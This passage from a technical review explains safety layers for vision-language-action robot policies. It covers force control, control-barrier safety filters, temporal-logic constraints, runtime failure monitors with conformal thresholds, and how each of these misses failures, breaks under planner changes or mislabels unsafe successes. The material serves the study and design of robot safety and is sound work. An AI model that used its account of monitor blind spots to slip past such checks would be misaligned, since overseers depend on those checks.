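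No type of memory was best for every task. Written subgoals worked well for counting, and earlier frames worked better for timing and for copying movements. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 40 attempts without memory, 19 with written subgoals and 25 with earlier frames. People who chose the next step from a list, with perfect control of the robot, scored 90.5% in the simulated tasks.

Memory can help much more on some tasks. On a different benchmark for two-armed robots, *BridgeVLA++* (2026) reports 96.0% success with memory and 18.9% without it. The robot learned from 50 demonstrations of each task, so the result does not show that the same memory would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

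A robot's memory can also keep a fact after it has stopped being true. If someone empties the full cup while the camera faces the other way, the stored frame still shows coffee. The robot has to look again to correct the error, but it may be less likely to do so if its memory is good.

### Errors that stay hidden until contact

A stale belief may do no harm for most of a task. Suppose a user asks the robot to bring the full cup and put the empty one in the dishwasher, and the robot has mixed them up. It can carry the full cup across the kitchen without spilling, and the mistake causes damage only when the robot turns that cup upside down over the rack.

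Kim and colleagues describe this as a general danger in long tasks, where an error in planning can remain dormant until the robot handles an object much later. They also count it as a safety failure when a robot permanently loses the ability to recover during a task. They argue both points from the structure of these tasks and do not measure how often either happens.

A state is recoverable if the robot can still finish or stop without breaking any of the user's conditions. A robot can lose that option before its cameras show anything wrong. Suppose it carries the full cup toward the laptop at one metre per second, and the coffee spills if its surface tilts more than 10 degrees relative to the rim. If the hand stays level and slows down steadily, the surface tilts by an angle θ, where

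tan θ = deceleration / g

and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The robot can therefore brake at no more than about 1.7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × deceleration) ≈ 0.29 metres

This ignores sloshing, which would make a spill more likely. If the robot treats the cup as empty, it might brake at 5 metres per second squared and need only 10 centimetres to stop. It could then be 20 centimetres from the laptop, still at full speed, and calculate that it has plenty of room. If the cup is actually full, the robot will either spill the coffee by braking hard or hit the laptop by braking gently. Swerving also tilts the coffee, because it requires sideways acceleration.

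At that moment, the cup is upright and nothing has touched the laptop. A failure detector that looked only for spills and collisions would have nothing to detect. To prevent the accident, the robot would have had to check what was in the cup before speeding up.

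## From policy to physical contact: force limits and safety filters

Suppose the arm is holding the right cup upright above the table, clear of the laptop. The user also asked the robot to set it down gently. Most policies output only positions, so "gently" will have no effect unless it is converted into a speed, a stiffness or a force limit somewhere between the planner and the motors.

### How a position becomes a force

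Many arms use impedance control, which makes the hand move as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

force = K × (target position − actual position) − D × velocity

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, in newtons per metre, and D is the damping. This formula does much the same for the whole hand as the earlier servo formula does for each joint.

Take the earlier example of a target 1 centimetre below the tabletop. Once the cup is standing still on the table, the velocity is zero and only the spring term remains:

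2,000 N/m × 0.01 m = 20 N

200 N/m × 0.01 m = 2 N

The policy's output is the same in both cases, but the first push presses on the cup as hard as a 2-kilogram weight would, and the second as hard as a 200-gram weight. A policy whose estimate of the table's height is off by a centimetre causes the same forces by accident.

An arm set to low stiffness for every task would hold its position poorly. If the controller does not allow for 300 grams of coffee, the extra weight pulls the hand down by 1.5 millimetres at 2,000 N/m and by 1.5 centimetres at 200 N/m. At low stiffness, the controller therefore needs information about which cup is full.

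Low stiffness also does little to soften the first moment of contact, which depends mainly on speed. Without damping, the force peaks at about

speed × √(moving mass × stiffness of the surfaces)

With a moving mass of 1 kilogram and a surface stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a cup lowered at 10 centimetres per second hits the table with a peak force of about 32 N, reached within 5 milliseconds. At 2 centimetres per second, the peak is about 6 N. To set a cup down gently, the robot has to slow down before the cup touches the table and then press lightly.

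### Giving "gently" a value

*Tactile-VLA* (2025) tested whether words like "gently" and "firmly" change the force a robot applies. In two versions of π0, the force was unrelated to the adverb. The paper's own model, which uses touch sensors and controls force as well as position, applied 0.75 N for "gently" and 1.98 N for "firmly".

Other policies do respond to such words. In *Tacinf*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the grip force of four versions of their policy on three tasks, in simulation and on a real robot. On every task, the average grip was stronger when the policy was told to be firm than when it was told to be gentle, though the forces varied from object to object. A policy needs suitable examples to learn this, and ordinary demonstrations contain few, because most record only whether the gripper was open or closed.

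Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, therefore made their own examples. They replayed existing demonstrations in simulation with different gripper stiffness and damping, so that the same movement produced either a light or a tight grip. They then added "gently" or "firmly" to each instruction to match the grip. The policy learned to output a target force along with each position. A fixed controller then shifts the gripper in proportion to the difference between the target force and the measured force. In simulation, gentle instructions reduced the average grip force by more than 70%, while task success stayed high.

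In these systems, engineers decide how many newtons a word stands for. *Opt2VLA* (2026) ties "gently", "firmly" and "strongly" to force ranges that are fixed across all tasks. A paper cup and a cast-iron pan would then get the same range for "gently", so the controller would receive the word without the precision that each object requires.

### Policies that measure or limit force

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and uses a VLM to set the stiffness. The VLM uses the images, the instruction and the measured forces to classify the hand as moving freely, approaching an object, touching it or withdrawing. It then sets a high stiffness for free movement and a low one for contact, with new values about every half second. Between updates, the controller reads the force sensor 1,000 times a second and can cut the stiffness to as little as a fifth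 of the VLM's value.

The researchers tested this with three VLAs on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and closing a drawer. They stopped a rollout and counted it as a failure if the force exceeded 30 N in three consecutive readings. Average success rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, so more than four in five attempts still failed. Requiring three readings screens out sensor noise, but it could also miss the impact of a cup that lands hard, because the peak force lasts only milliseconds. The limit was also the same for every task, so a robot that pressed a cup onto the table with 20 N would have passed the force check.

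A policy can also receive the force limit as an input. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained assembly policies in simulation, giving each one a force threshold and penalizing it in proportion to any force above that threshold. They varied the controller's stiffness during training without giving the policy its value, so the policy had to adjust its movements to the forces it measured. On a real arm, the policy inserted a peg in 84% of 45 trials with an average force of 5.5 N. A similar policy without force readings, varied stiffness or the penalty succeeded in 64% of trials and averaged 11.8 N.

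Here the gentler policy also succeeded more often, partly because hard contact makes parts slip in the gripper. But the threshold only shapes training, and nothing enforces it when the robot runs. In another test, the robot had to close a buckle that needs 15 N. It started with a threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each failed attempt. In nine of ten trials the buckle closed on the third attempt, at 17.5 N, as expected. In the other trial it closed on the second attempt, so the robot must have exceeded its threshold of 12.5 N.

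Noseworthy and colleagues also point out that one threshold may not suit a whole task. The buckle needs a light touch until its halves are aligned and a hard push afterwards. With a full cup, the robot must keep a firm grip while setting it down gently.

Other developers build force into the VLA itself. *ForceVLA* (2025) adds readings from a force sensor to π0's inputs, and its successor also outputs target forces. In *ForceVLA2* (2026), Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues compared both models with π0 and π0.5 on five real tasks, such as wiping a vase and assembling gears, with 20 trials of each. ForceVLA2 succeeded in 66% of trials, ForceVLA in 35%, π0.5 in 31% and π0 in 18%. A version of π0 with force readings simply added succeeded in 17%, so access to the measurements was not enough. *FR-VLA* (2026) addresses this by learning when force readings should influence the movement, and *CompVLA*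 (2026) has the policy output a stiffness along with each motion.

In one trial of ForceVLA2, a researcher suddenly lowered the base under a bottle as the robot was about to press it. The arm followed the bottle down and completed the press, while the other VLAs failed to keep stable contact. A robot with a target force can correct a wrong estimate of the table's height in the same way. But the success rates do not show how often any of these models pressed too hard.

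### How a safety filter changes an action

Many safety filters between policy and controller use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The safe set contains all states with h ≥ 0. For the laptop, h could be the distance from the hand to the laptop minus a 10-centimetre margin.

The filter accepts an action only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

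where α is a positive constant. The hand may move toward the laptop, but its permitted speed shrinks with the remaining distance. With α = 10 per second, it may approach at 0.3 metres per second when 3 centimetres remain, and at 0.1 when 1 centimetre remains. If the condition holds at every moment, h at time t is at least

h(0) × e^(−αt)

which never reaches zero. A hand that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

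When an action fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that passes:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all actions u that satisfy the condition

Suppose 3 centimetres remain, and the policy commands 0.5 metres per second toward the laptop and 0.2 sideways. The filter lowers the speed toward the laptop to 0.3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. It would not change a command to approach at 0.2 metres per second.

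### SafeLIBERO: a filter on π0.5

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, AEGIS, to π0.5 without retraining it. A VLM uses the instruction and an image of the scene to name the one obstacle most likely to be in the way. An object detector locates that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. Software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. Computing the corrected action takes about a third of a millisecond.

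To test the filter, the researchers built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or in the robot's path. Each model made 1,600 attempts. The table gives the results when the filter could change both the movement and the rotation of the hand.

| Task set | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task completed, π0.5 alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
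|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Without the filter, the robot hit something in more than four in five attempts. It could still complete the task after a collision, so the last two columns include unsafe successes. Average success rose with the filter because collisions often ruin the task, for example when an obstacle falls over and hides the target object.

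The robot still collided in 31% of attempts with AEGIS, even though Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the VLM has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both it and the gripper. But the VLM sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector misplaced it. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the surface points as likely errors, which can make the obstacle appear smaller than it is. The filter protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

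### Ruling out actions with temporal logic

Some policies choose each action from a fixed list, as a language model chooses its next word. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) adjusts the probabilities of these actions to enforce rules written in signal temporal logic, a relative of the LTL described earlier that can also express numerical limits. For each action on the list, a simple model of the robot's motion predicts the robot's next position. If that position breaks the rule, the hard version sets the action's probability to zero. The soft version makes actions more likely the further they keep the robot from breaking the rule, but excludes none.

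The researchers tested three policies, which search simulated houses for objects, under two rules. One rule forbade certain areas, and the other confined the robot to certain rooms. The table averages the results over the policies and rules.

| Method | Rule kept | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 73.9% | 81.8% |
| Turn on the spot instead of taking a forbidden action | 100% | 72.0% |
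| Hard version | 100% | 74.8% |
| Soft version | 87.4% | 78.5% |

With perfect compliance, the success rate fell by about seven points even under the better of the two strict methods. The soft version recovered about half of that loss but broke the rule in one in eight attempts.

These robots only had to drive, and a simple motion model predicts driving well. It is much harder to predict how a grasp will go or how a cup will land. The later version of the paper, *SafeDec*, limits its title to navigation. The method also needs accurate information about the robot's position, and rules that a roboticist has written in advance. Both rules in the test had to hold at every moment, whereas a rule like "upright until set down" also depends on which step the robot has reached.

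### Contact that is hard to model

An engineer can write down h for the distance between two solid objects, but this is much harder for a sloshing drink, a cup that starts to slip or a bag that changes shape. Even with a rigid table, a filter that uses only the measured force acts too late. The force is zero until the cup touches the table, so the filter allows any speed before contact. In the example above, the force then rises by about 10 N in the first millisecond.

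An alternative is to train a network to predict trouble from experience. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system whose learned model predicts the situation up to two seconds after each of several candidate action chunks and estimates the risk that the robot will collide, get stuck or fail. These estimates are used only to rank the candidates. A separate check with fixed rules removes every candidate that would break a geometric or mechanical limit, whatever the network predicts.

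On LIBERO's Long set, the full system, which includes a learned network, succeeded 7 percentage points more often than one with the fixed check alone. The network still missed 14% of collisions, and Zhong and colleagues attribute every guarantee to the fixed check. The network therefore helps most with contact that nobody can model, which the guarantees do not cover.

### What the proof assumes

Kim and colleagues say that a plan check guarantees only the constraint that someone has encoded, and the same is true of a safety filter. Staying in the safe set protects the laptop only if three further conditions hold.

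The model of the robot has to be accurate. AEGIS is built as if the hand reached each commanded velocity instantly, but a real arm takes time to slow down, and longer with a heavy load. Zhong and colleagues exclude loads missing from the robot's model from their guarantees, along with blind spots and soft obstacles. A full cup that the robot treats as empty is one example of such a load.

Safety also depends heavily on the robot perceiving the scene correctly, as the AEGIS collisions show. If the detector places a laptop 15 centimetres too far away, the laptop loses its whole 10-centimetre margin, even though the filter calculates that h stays above zero throughout.

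Finally, the force limit itself has to be right. A filter that correctly enforces a 30 N limit can still let the arm crush a paper cup. Engineers can look to industrial standards for contact with people, but somebody has to choose the limits for this user's cup and laptop.

The filter must also have a safe action available. When no candidate passes, Zhong and colleagues have the robot try four things in order: stop, back up to the last state with a permitted action, search again among more candidates, and ask a person to take over. They assume that the robot can always stop safely, which is reasonable for an arm on its own, but an arm carrying a full cup can spill it by stopping abruptly.

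### What a filter cannot repair

A filter enforces only the constraints it receives. AEGIS protects the single obstacle that its VLM identifies. If the VLM identifies the second cup, AEGIS does not protect the laptop. If the planner left out "keep it upright", there may be no h for tilt, in which case the filter will allow any angle.

The filter can cause the harm that the missing constraint would have prevented. Suppose the hand carries the full cup toward the laptop as fast as the barrier condition allows. Its deceleration is then α times its speed, or 10 metres per second squared at 1 metre per second and α = 10. The coffee spills above about 1.7 metres per second squared, as calculated earlier, so the filter keeps the hand away from the laptop but throws coffee toward it. Preventing this requires a smaller α or a separate limit on acceleration, and the engineer or software that sets either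 one needs the information that the cup is full.

A robot can also carry out a harmful goal without breaking any limit. If it has mixed up the two cups, it can slowly turn the full one upside down over the dishwasher, with a light grip and at a safe distance from everything. It can smoothly hand a scalding cup to a child. The position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* makes a similar distinction between action safety, which means respecting physical limits, and decision safety, which means doing something appropriate in the situation. Force and distance limits address only action safety.

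A filter that changes an action can also create problems for the layers above it. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes steered the arm around an obstacle and into positions that π0.5 had rarely encountered in training, such as unusually high above the table. The arm then moved erratically and did not return to the task. This may explain why success on the Long set fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, since the filter has more chances to push the arm off its usual path during a longer task.

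The plan can fail in the same way. Suppose a planner moves on after a fixed time, like the orchestrator in *LADDER*, and allows four seconds for lowering the cup before it sends "open the gripper". If the filter has slowed the arm near the laptop, the cup may still be 5 centimetres above the table when the fingers open, even though the plan, the policy and the filter have each worked as intended.

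### Filters designed to preserve the task

Designers of newer filters respond that this last problem is a flaw of particular methods. A filter that makes the smallest possible change leaves most actions unchanged, and average success rose with AEGIS. Several recent methods also take the rest of the task into account.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, start from the observation that an action can pass every immediate check and still lead to a dead end. They would like to rank each candidate action by

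P(the policy completes the task safely | history, action)

which averages over everything the policy and the world might do afterwards. If this probability is zero, the policy has no safe way to finish after that action, though another controller might. Computing it exactly while the robot moves is impractical, so their method approximates it, and only when an alarm indicates that the current action needs a second look.

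In one simulated attempt to find an apple, the unfiltered policy kept retrying a blocked move and failed with a safety cost of 23. A filter that considered only the next action ended the attempt early, with a safety cost of 3, before the robot reached the apple. The new method reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. Across six test settings, it lowered the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, so in some settings it made almost no difference. Its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's. The method can also miss dead ends, because it examines only actions that set off the alarm.

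Other designs apply the constraint while the policy is generating the movement, rather than correcting it afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier condition into the steps in which a VLA refines random noise into a movement. On SafeLIBERO, the robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of attempts and completed the task in 81.62%, both higher than with a filter that corrects one action at a time. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) calculates the smallest change to the policy's probabilities that satisfies a temporal-logic rule, which can cover order and timing, with a required level of confidence.

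These results are good evidence that a filter need not reduce task success, at least when the obstacle is a solid object in plain view. They are weaker evidence about force, because SafeLIBERO measures collisions.

*STeP* (2026) also helps constraints reach the filter. It translates the user's instruction into a temporal-logic formula and keeps that formula available to the motion-planning layer until the task ends. In its tests, a learned policy and a version that only penalized rule violations often completed the task while breaking a condition, especially one about space or order. STeP did so less often. But like the translation methods described earlier, it can enforce only conditions that the user stated or an engineer added, and only if it translates them correctly.

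## From execution back to the planner: failure alarms and recovery

Suppose the full cup slips a centimetre in the robot's fingers on the way to the table. The force readings change, the controller tightens the grip, and the policy pauses. The cup still arrives, so the planner receives only "done". If it then orders the same movement with another full cup, its input contains no sign that a firmer grip might be needed.

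A report of "failed" can leave out just as much. The fingers may have closed on air, or they may be holding a full cup that is slowly slipping. Opening the hand to try again is harmless in the first case but drops the cup in the second. The earlier test for harmful loss therefore also applies from execution back to the planner, with the report as the message and the planner as the layer that has to choose. Camera images may show the planner which case it is in, but a slow slip is hard to see.

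Sometimes no report of the failure reaches the planner. For *HELM* (2026), two annotators examined 83 failed attempts by OpenVLA at long tasks. In 26% of them, the robot moved on to later subgoals after an action had failed, and at least one more failure followed within ten steps.

Developers try to close this gap with runtime monitors, which watch a rollout and raise an alarm when they detect or predict failure.

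### Reading failure from inside the policy

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that uses numbers the VLA computes anyway. At each step, it takes the values in the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns them into movements, and combines them into one vector, e. A small network g then rates the vector, and a function σ converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. In one version, the failure score is the running total:

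s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Developers train g on complete rollouts labelled only "success" or "failure". Training raises the score throughout failed rollouts and lowers it throughout successful ones. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step.

A running total can grow simply because a rollout is longer. In LIBERO, a rollout stops when it succeeds, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so a score that only counted steps would separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* corrects for this by comparing all rollouts of a task at the same length.

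The usual measure of such a score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. On tasks the monitor had not been trained on, this version averaged 78% in simulation. On a real arm, it reached 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones.

To judge the alarms' lead time, people watched recordings of failed rollouts and marked when they would have taken over. Many alarms came before that moment. With the VLA π0-FAST on LIBERO, the monitor had already flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. No object could have slipped that early, so the score probably reflects which scenes this policy is likely to fail in. Such a warning is useful before the robot starts, but it gives the planner no information about what later goes wrong.

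### A threshold from nine successful rollouts

To turn a score into an alarm, *SAFE* sets a threshold by conformal prediction, the method used earlier to limit translation errors. The samples are now successful rollouts. In the simplest form, a developer collects nine of them and notes the highest score that each one reached:

0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.60

To keep false alarms to α = 20%, the developer takes the score in position

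(9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8

which is 0.47. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score goes above it.

If a tenth successful rollout comes from the same source and we rank all ten by their highest scores, the new one is equally likely to land in any position. Its highest score exceeds 0.47 only if it ranks in the top two, which has probability 2/10. For α = 10%, the threshold would be 0.60. For 5%, the formula requires a tenth score, which does not exist, so the developer needs at least 19 successful rollouts.

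Many monitors let the threshold vary during the rollout, because some stages normally produce higher scores than others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, use

threshold(t) = μ(t) + q × σ(t)

μ(t) is the average score of the successful rollouts at step t, and σ(t) is a measure of their spread, not the function above. Each calibration rollout gets one number, the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average, in units of the spread, and q comes from the ranking of those numbers. If q = 2 and the scores have an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.05 while the robot carries a cup, the threshold is 0.3. If they have an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1 during grasping, the threshold is 0.6. A score of 0.45 would then raise an alarm during carrying but not during grasping.

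The probability that a new successful rollout ever triggers an alarm is guaranteed to be at most α. This assumes that the new rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, meaning that every ordering of them all was equally likely. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of nine can produce a false alarm rate above α.

This guarantee applies only to successful rollouts, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Setting α = 10% also doesn't mean that 90% of alarms are correct. Suppose 5% of rollouts fail, and the monitor flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. In 1,000 rollouts, it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are correct.

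Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set a threshold that has to keep false alarms below one target and the share of failures flagged in time above another. Calibrating it requires failed rollouts with the moment of failure marked in each. Both targets held in every run for which the method certified a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm target still held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for earlier methods, but a robot maker could not rely on meeting that target on a new task.

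### Novelty, hesitation and lack of progress

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that needs data only from successful rollouts, since collecting failures can cause damage. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the scene is and how uncertain the policy is. For unfamiliarity, the researchers train one network to reproduce the outputs of a second, random network on images from successful rollouts. The mismatch between the two networks grows on images unlike the training images. For uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate many action chunks for the same images and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of variance, because variance can be high simply when there are two good ways around an obstacle. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period.

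Novelty alone is a poor sign of failure. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), simulated robots tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three monitors that compared camera images with images from earlier successes raised an alarm in every successful attempt.

Sentinel uses two monitors to detect failures. The policy plans further ahead than it executes, so consecutive action chunks overlap. The first monitor compares the overlapping parts and adds up the differences, which detects erratic behaviour quickly. A robot can also fail while its action chunks stay consistent, for example by smoothly putting a cup in the wrong place, so the second monitor uses a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, to assess from video whether the task is progressing. In simulated tests where most failures were of this second kind, the consistency check caught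 44% of the failures, and the two monitors together caught 93%.

The table shows FIPER's averages over five tasks, two of them on real robots, and Sentinel's results from 20 attempts by a real robot to push a chair into place.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
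| FIPER, more sensitive threshold without one | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| Sentinel, consistency only | 80% | 10% | 9.8 seconds |
| Sentinel, GPT-4o only | 90% | 0% | 12.9 seconds |
| Sentinel, both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds |

Sentinel's rates are rough because they are based on ten successes and ten failures, so a single false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

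In FIPER's first row, where the assumption fails, the monitor flagged 16% of successful rollouts, even though Römer and colleagues averaged over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. Many test rollouts had altered objects or starting positions that were absent from calibration. The researchers also trained the novelty detector on the calibration rollouts, which their proof strictly rules out.

One of the two systems requires both of its signals to raise an alarm, while the other requires only one. If each signal has a false-alarm rate of at most α, an alarm that needs both also has a rate of at most α, but an alarm that needs only one can have a rate as high as 2α. When either of FIPER's signals could raise the alarm, the guaranteed threshold caught 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successes. A household robot that stopped that often would be useless, although an operator might accept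 so many false alarms during a short, dangerous step.

### Warning signs that depend on the policy

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether the commanded movements alone reveal failure, using three small imitation-learning policies in simulation. VQ-BeT builds movements from a fixed set of learned codes, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a smooth path, and ACT outputs action chunks. The table gives the ROC-AUC of three warning signs.

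| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reversals of direction | 93% | 91% | 79% |
| Jerky movement | 88% | 69% | 41% |
| Exceeding a speed limit | 69% | 52% | 41% |

Jerky movement is a good sign of failure for VQ-BeT but useless for Diffusion Policy, which tends to fail smoothly. A developer who replaces one policy with another may therefore need a different monitor. Speed violations predict little for VQ-BeT, Diffusion Policy or ACT, although a speed limit still makes collisions less severe. ACT was tested on a different task from the other two, which may partly explain why its results differ. Gupta calculated each sign over a whole attempt, so the figures do not show how early a warning would come. None of these signs can detect a policy moving smoothly and confidently toward the wrong cup.

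Foresight uses a world model instead of the policy's internals. Before the robot executes an action chunk, the world model predicts how the scene will change, and a second network scores the sequence of predictions so far. The sequence matters because the same image can mean different things at different stages of a task. A cup on the table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after a lift, and the goal after placement.

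Zhang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. On LIBERO's Long set, where successful rollouts last about 250 steps, Foresight scored 94% and the best SAFE version 88%. The scores were 80% and 74% on tasks of about 1,500 steps, and 78% and 64% on household tasks of about 8,600 steps. For each method and benchmark, they chose the false-alarm limit that gave the best result. For Foresight on the household tasks, that limit was 20%, and a stricter one would presumably have caught fewer failures.

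The monitor transferred better from π0.5 to ACT than from ACT to π0.5. When trained on real rollouts of π0.5, it separated ACT's failures from its successes with a ROC-AUC of 94%, but it reached only 56% on π0.5 after training on ACT's rollouts. The paper suggests that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and returns for it, and that a monitor trained on ACT may mistake this recovery for failure.

Foresight also takes 183 milliseconds per prediction on a data-centre processor. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 18 centimetres in that time. The full cup needed another 29 centimetres to stop without spilling, so the monitor would have to detect trouble while the hand was still at least 47 centimetres from the laptop. In the Sentinel experiments, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough to notice a stalled task but too slow to prevent a spill.

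### When the planner changes

Suppose the developer calibrated the monitor with one planner and then installs a better one. The new planner issues the instruction "lift the mug" instead of "take the cup", and it starts each step from slightly different arm positions. The policy handles these changes well, but the unfamiliar inputs raise every successful rollout's highest score by 0.1. Four of the nine calibration rollouts above would then exceed 0.47, a false-alarm rate of 44% instead of 20%. If the change lowered the scores of failing rollouts instead, the monitor would miss more failures, which the guarantee never covered.

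None of the experiments above replaced a planner, but several tested similar changes. When *SAFE* applied thresholds to tasks absent from calibration, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of five test settings. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) varied the instruction wording, clutter and objects, then included rollouts with these variations in the monitor's training and calibration. It reports F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught and is 1 for a perfect monitor. For π0 on a real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but most attempts in that test failed, so always raising an alarm would have scored 0.73. For π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always raising an alarm.

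A threshold that varies with time can also become unreliable when a new planner changes the pace of the task. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses such a threshold to follow the normal rise and fall of scores. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant one, since step 100 of a slower rollout may belong to a different stage of the task. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes its threshold as "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee". The safest course is to recalibrate after every change of planner, but a developer who rents the planner from another company may not learn of every change.

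### Spills that count as successes

The monitors' training labels cause a different failure, even if no layer changes. Most of these monitors learn from whether the robot completed the task. If the robot spills half the coffee but still puts the cup on the table, the rollout is labeled a success, and training lowers the monitor's failure score for the movements that spilled the coffee. The section after next reports how often such unsafe successes occur.

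Calibration can make this worse. In the example with nine rollouts, the 10% threshold is 0.60, the highest score. If that score came from the rollout with the spill, the monitor will not raise an alarm for similar spills, and each missing alarm will count as a correct result. To avoid this, developers would have to label rollouts for the user's conditions as well as for the goal, then train and calibrate on those labels. Labeling is harder for a condition such as "gently", because the video may not show whether the robot met it.

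### Which layer was at fault

An alarm in any of these systems indicates that something is wrong but not where the problem began. Researchers who attribute failures to a stage mostly do so afterwards, using a fixed rule. *PACE-Bench* (2026) lists the interactions a task needs, such as approach, contact, grasp, stable hold, release and placement, and attributes the failure to the first one that is missing. *NovaPlan* (2026) attributes it to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot use. Across 30 trials of three long tasks, NovaPlan's failure rates were 20.0% for object tracking, 12.9% for depth estimation and 1.2% for checks on the state of the scene.

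Such rules are consistent but can assign a failure to the wrong layer. Suppose the task requires the full cup, but the planner sends only "take the cup" and the robot takes the empty one. A list of interactions will record a failed approach to the full cup, which looks like a fault in the policy even though the planner's message caused it. *PACE-Bench* describes its attribution as "behavioral rather than causal". *WorldFailBench* (2026), which sorts failures into planning, execution and indeterminate, also says that its labels do not establish causes inside the policy.

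Recovered errors make it harder to identify which step caused a failure. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers compared videos with the planner's history and the robot's states. If a robot missed a grasp, later succeeded and then failed to place the object, they attributed the failure to placement. That is reasonable if the second grasp was as good as any other. But if the first attempt turned the object so that only an awkward grip was possible, that attempt may have caused the placement to fail.

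*Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) addresses this dependence by training a model to estimate whether a failure came from a grasp unsuited to the task, an unstable grasp, or the movement afterwards, and then improving the part responsible. In one example on the paper's project page, a robot holds an orange badly but fails only when carrying it to a tray. More training in carrying would not have fixed the grasp. In the paper's tests, improving only one part, or both without attribution, did not reliably solve such failures.

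The more direct test replaces one layer's output with a correct one and repeats the attempt from the same state. *LADDER* did something similar by substituting the simulator's progress checks for the VLM's. In a real kitchen, a developer can rarely restore the same state, and the robot has to respond before anyone can run the test.

### Stop, retry, replan or ask

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the fingers just missed the cup, the robot can retry. If the policy does not recognise the object's name, retrying repeats the mistake, as it did with the corn and the screw. If someone has moved the cup, the robot needs to look again and perhaps make a new plan. If the robot cannot tell which cup the user wants, it should ask. Stopping works better when the arm is empty than when it is carrying a full cup.

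When the cause is uncertain, the robot can compare expected costs:

expected cost of a response = sum over causes of P(cause | alarm) × cost of the response for that cause

Suppose an alarm means either an empty hand or a slipping full cup. Let asking for help, with the grip held firm, cost 3 in both cases. Retrying costs 1 if the hand is empty and 50 if it drops the cup. With probability p that the hand holds the cup, retrying is better only if

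(1 − p) × 1 + p × 50 < 3

or p below about 4%. The costs are invented, but they show why a bare alarm is not enough. Even if nine alarms in ten came from an empty hand, the robot should ask, unless a force reading ruled out the cup.

Podolinsky and colleagues have the monitor predict one of ten failure modes, such as a failed grasp or no progress. They used these predictions to choose corrections on real robots and report higher success. On unseen tasks, however, they measure whether the true mode is among the monitor's top three predictions, which can call for three different responses. Kim and colleagues list deciding when to intervene under uncertainty among the field's immature areas.

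### Harm during recovery

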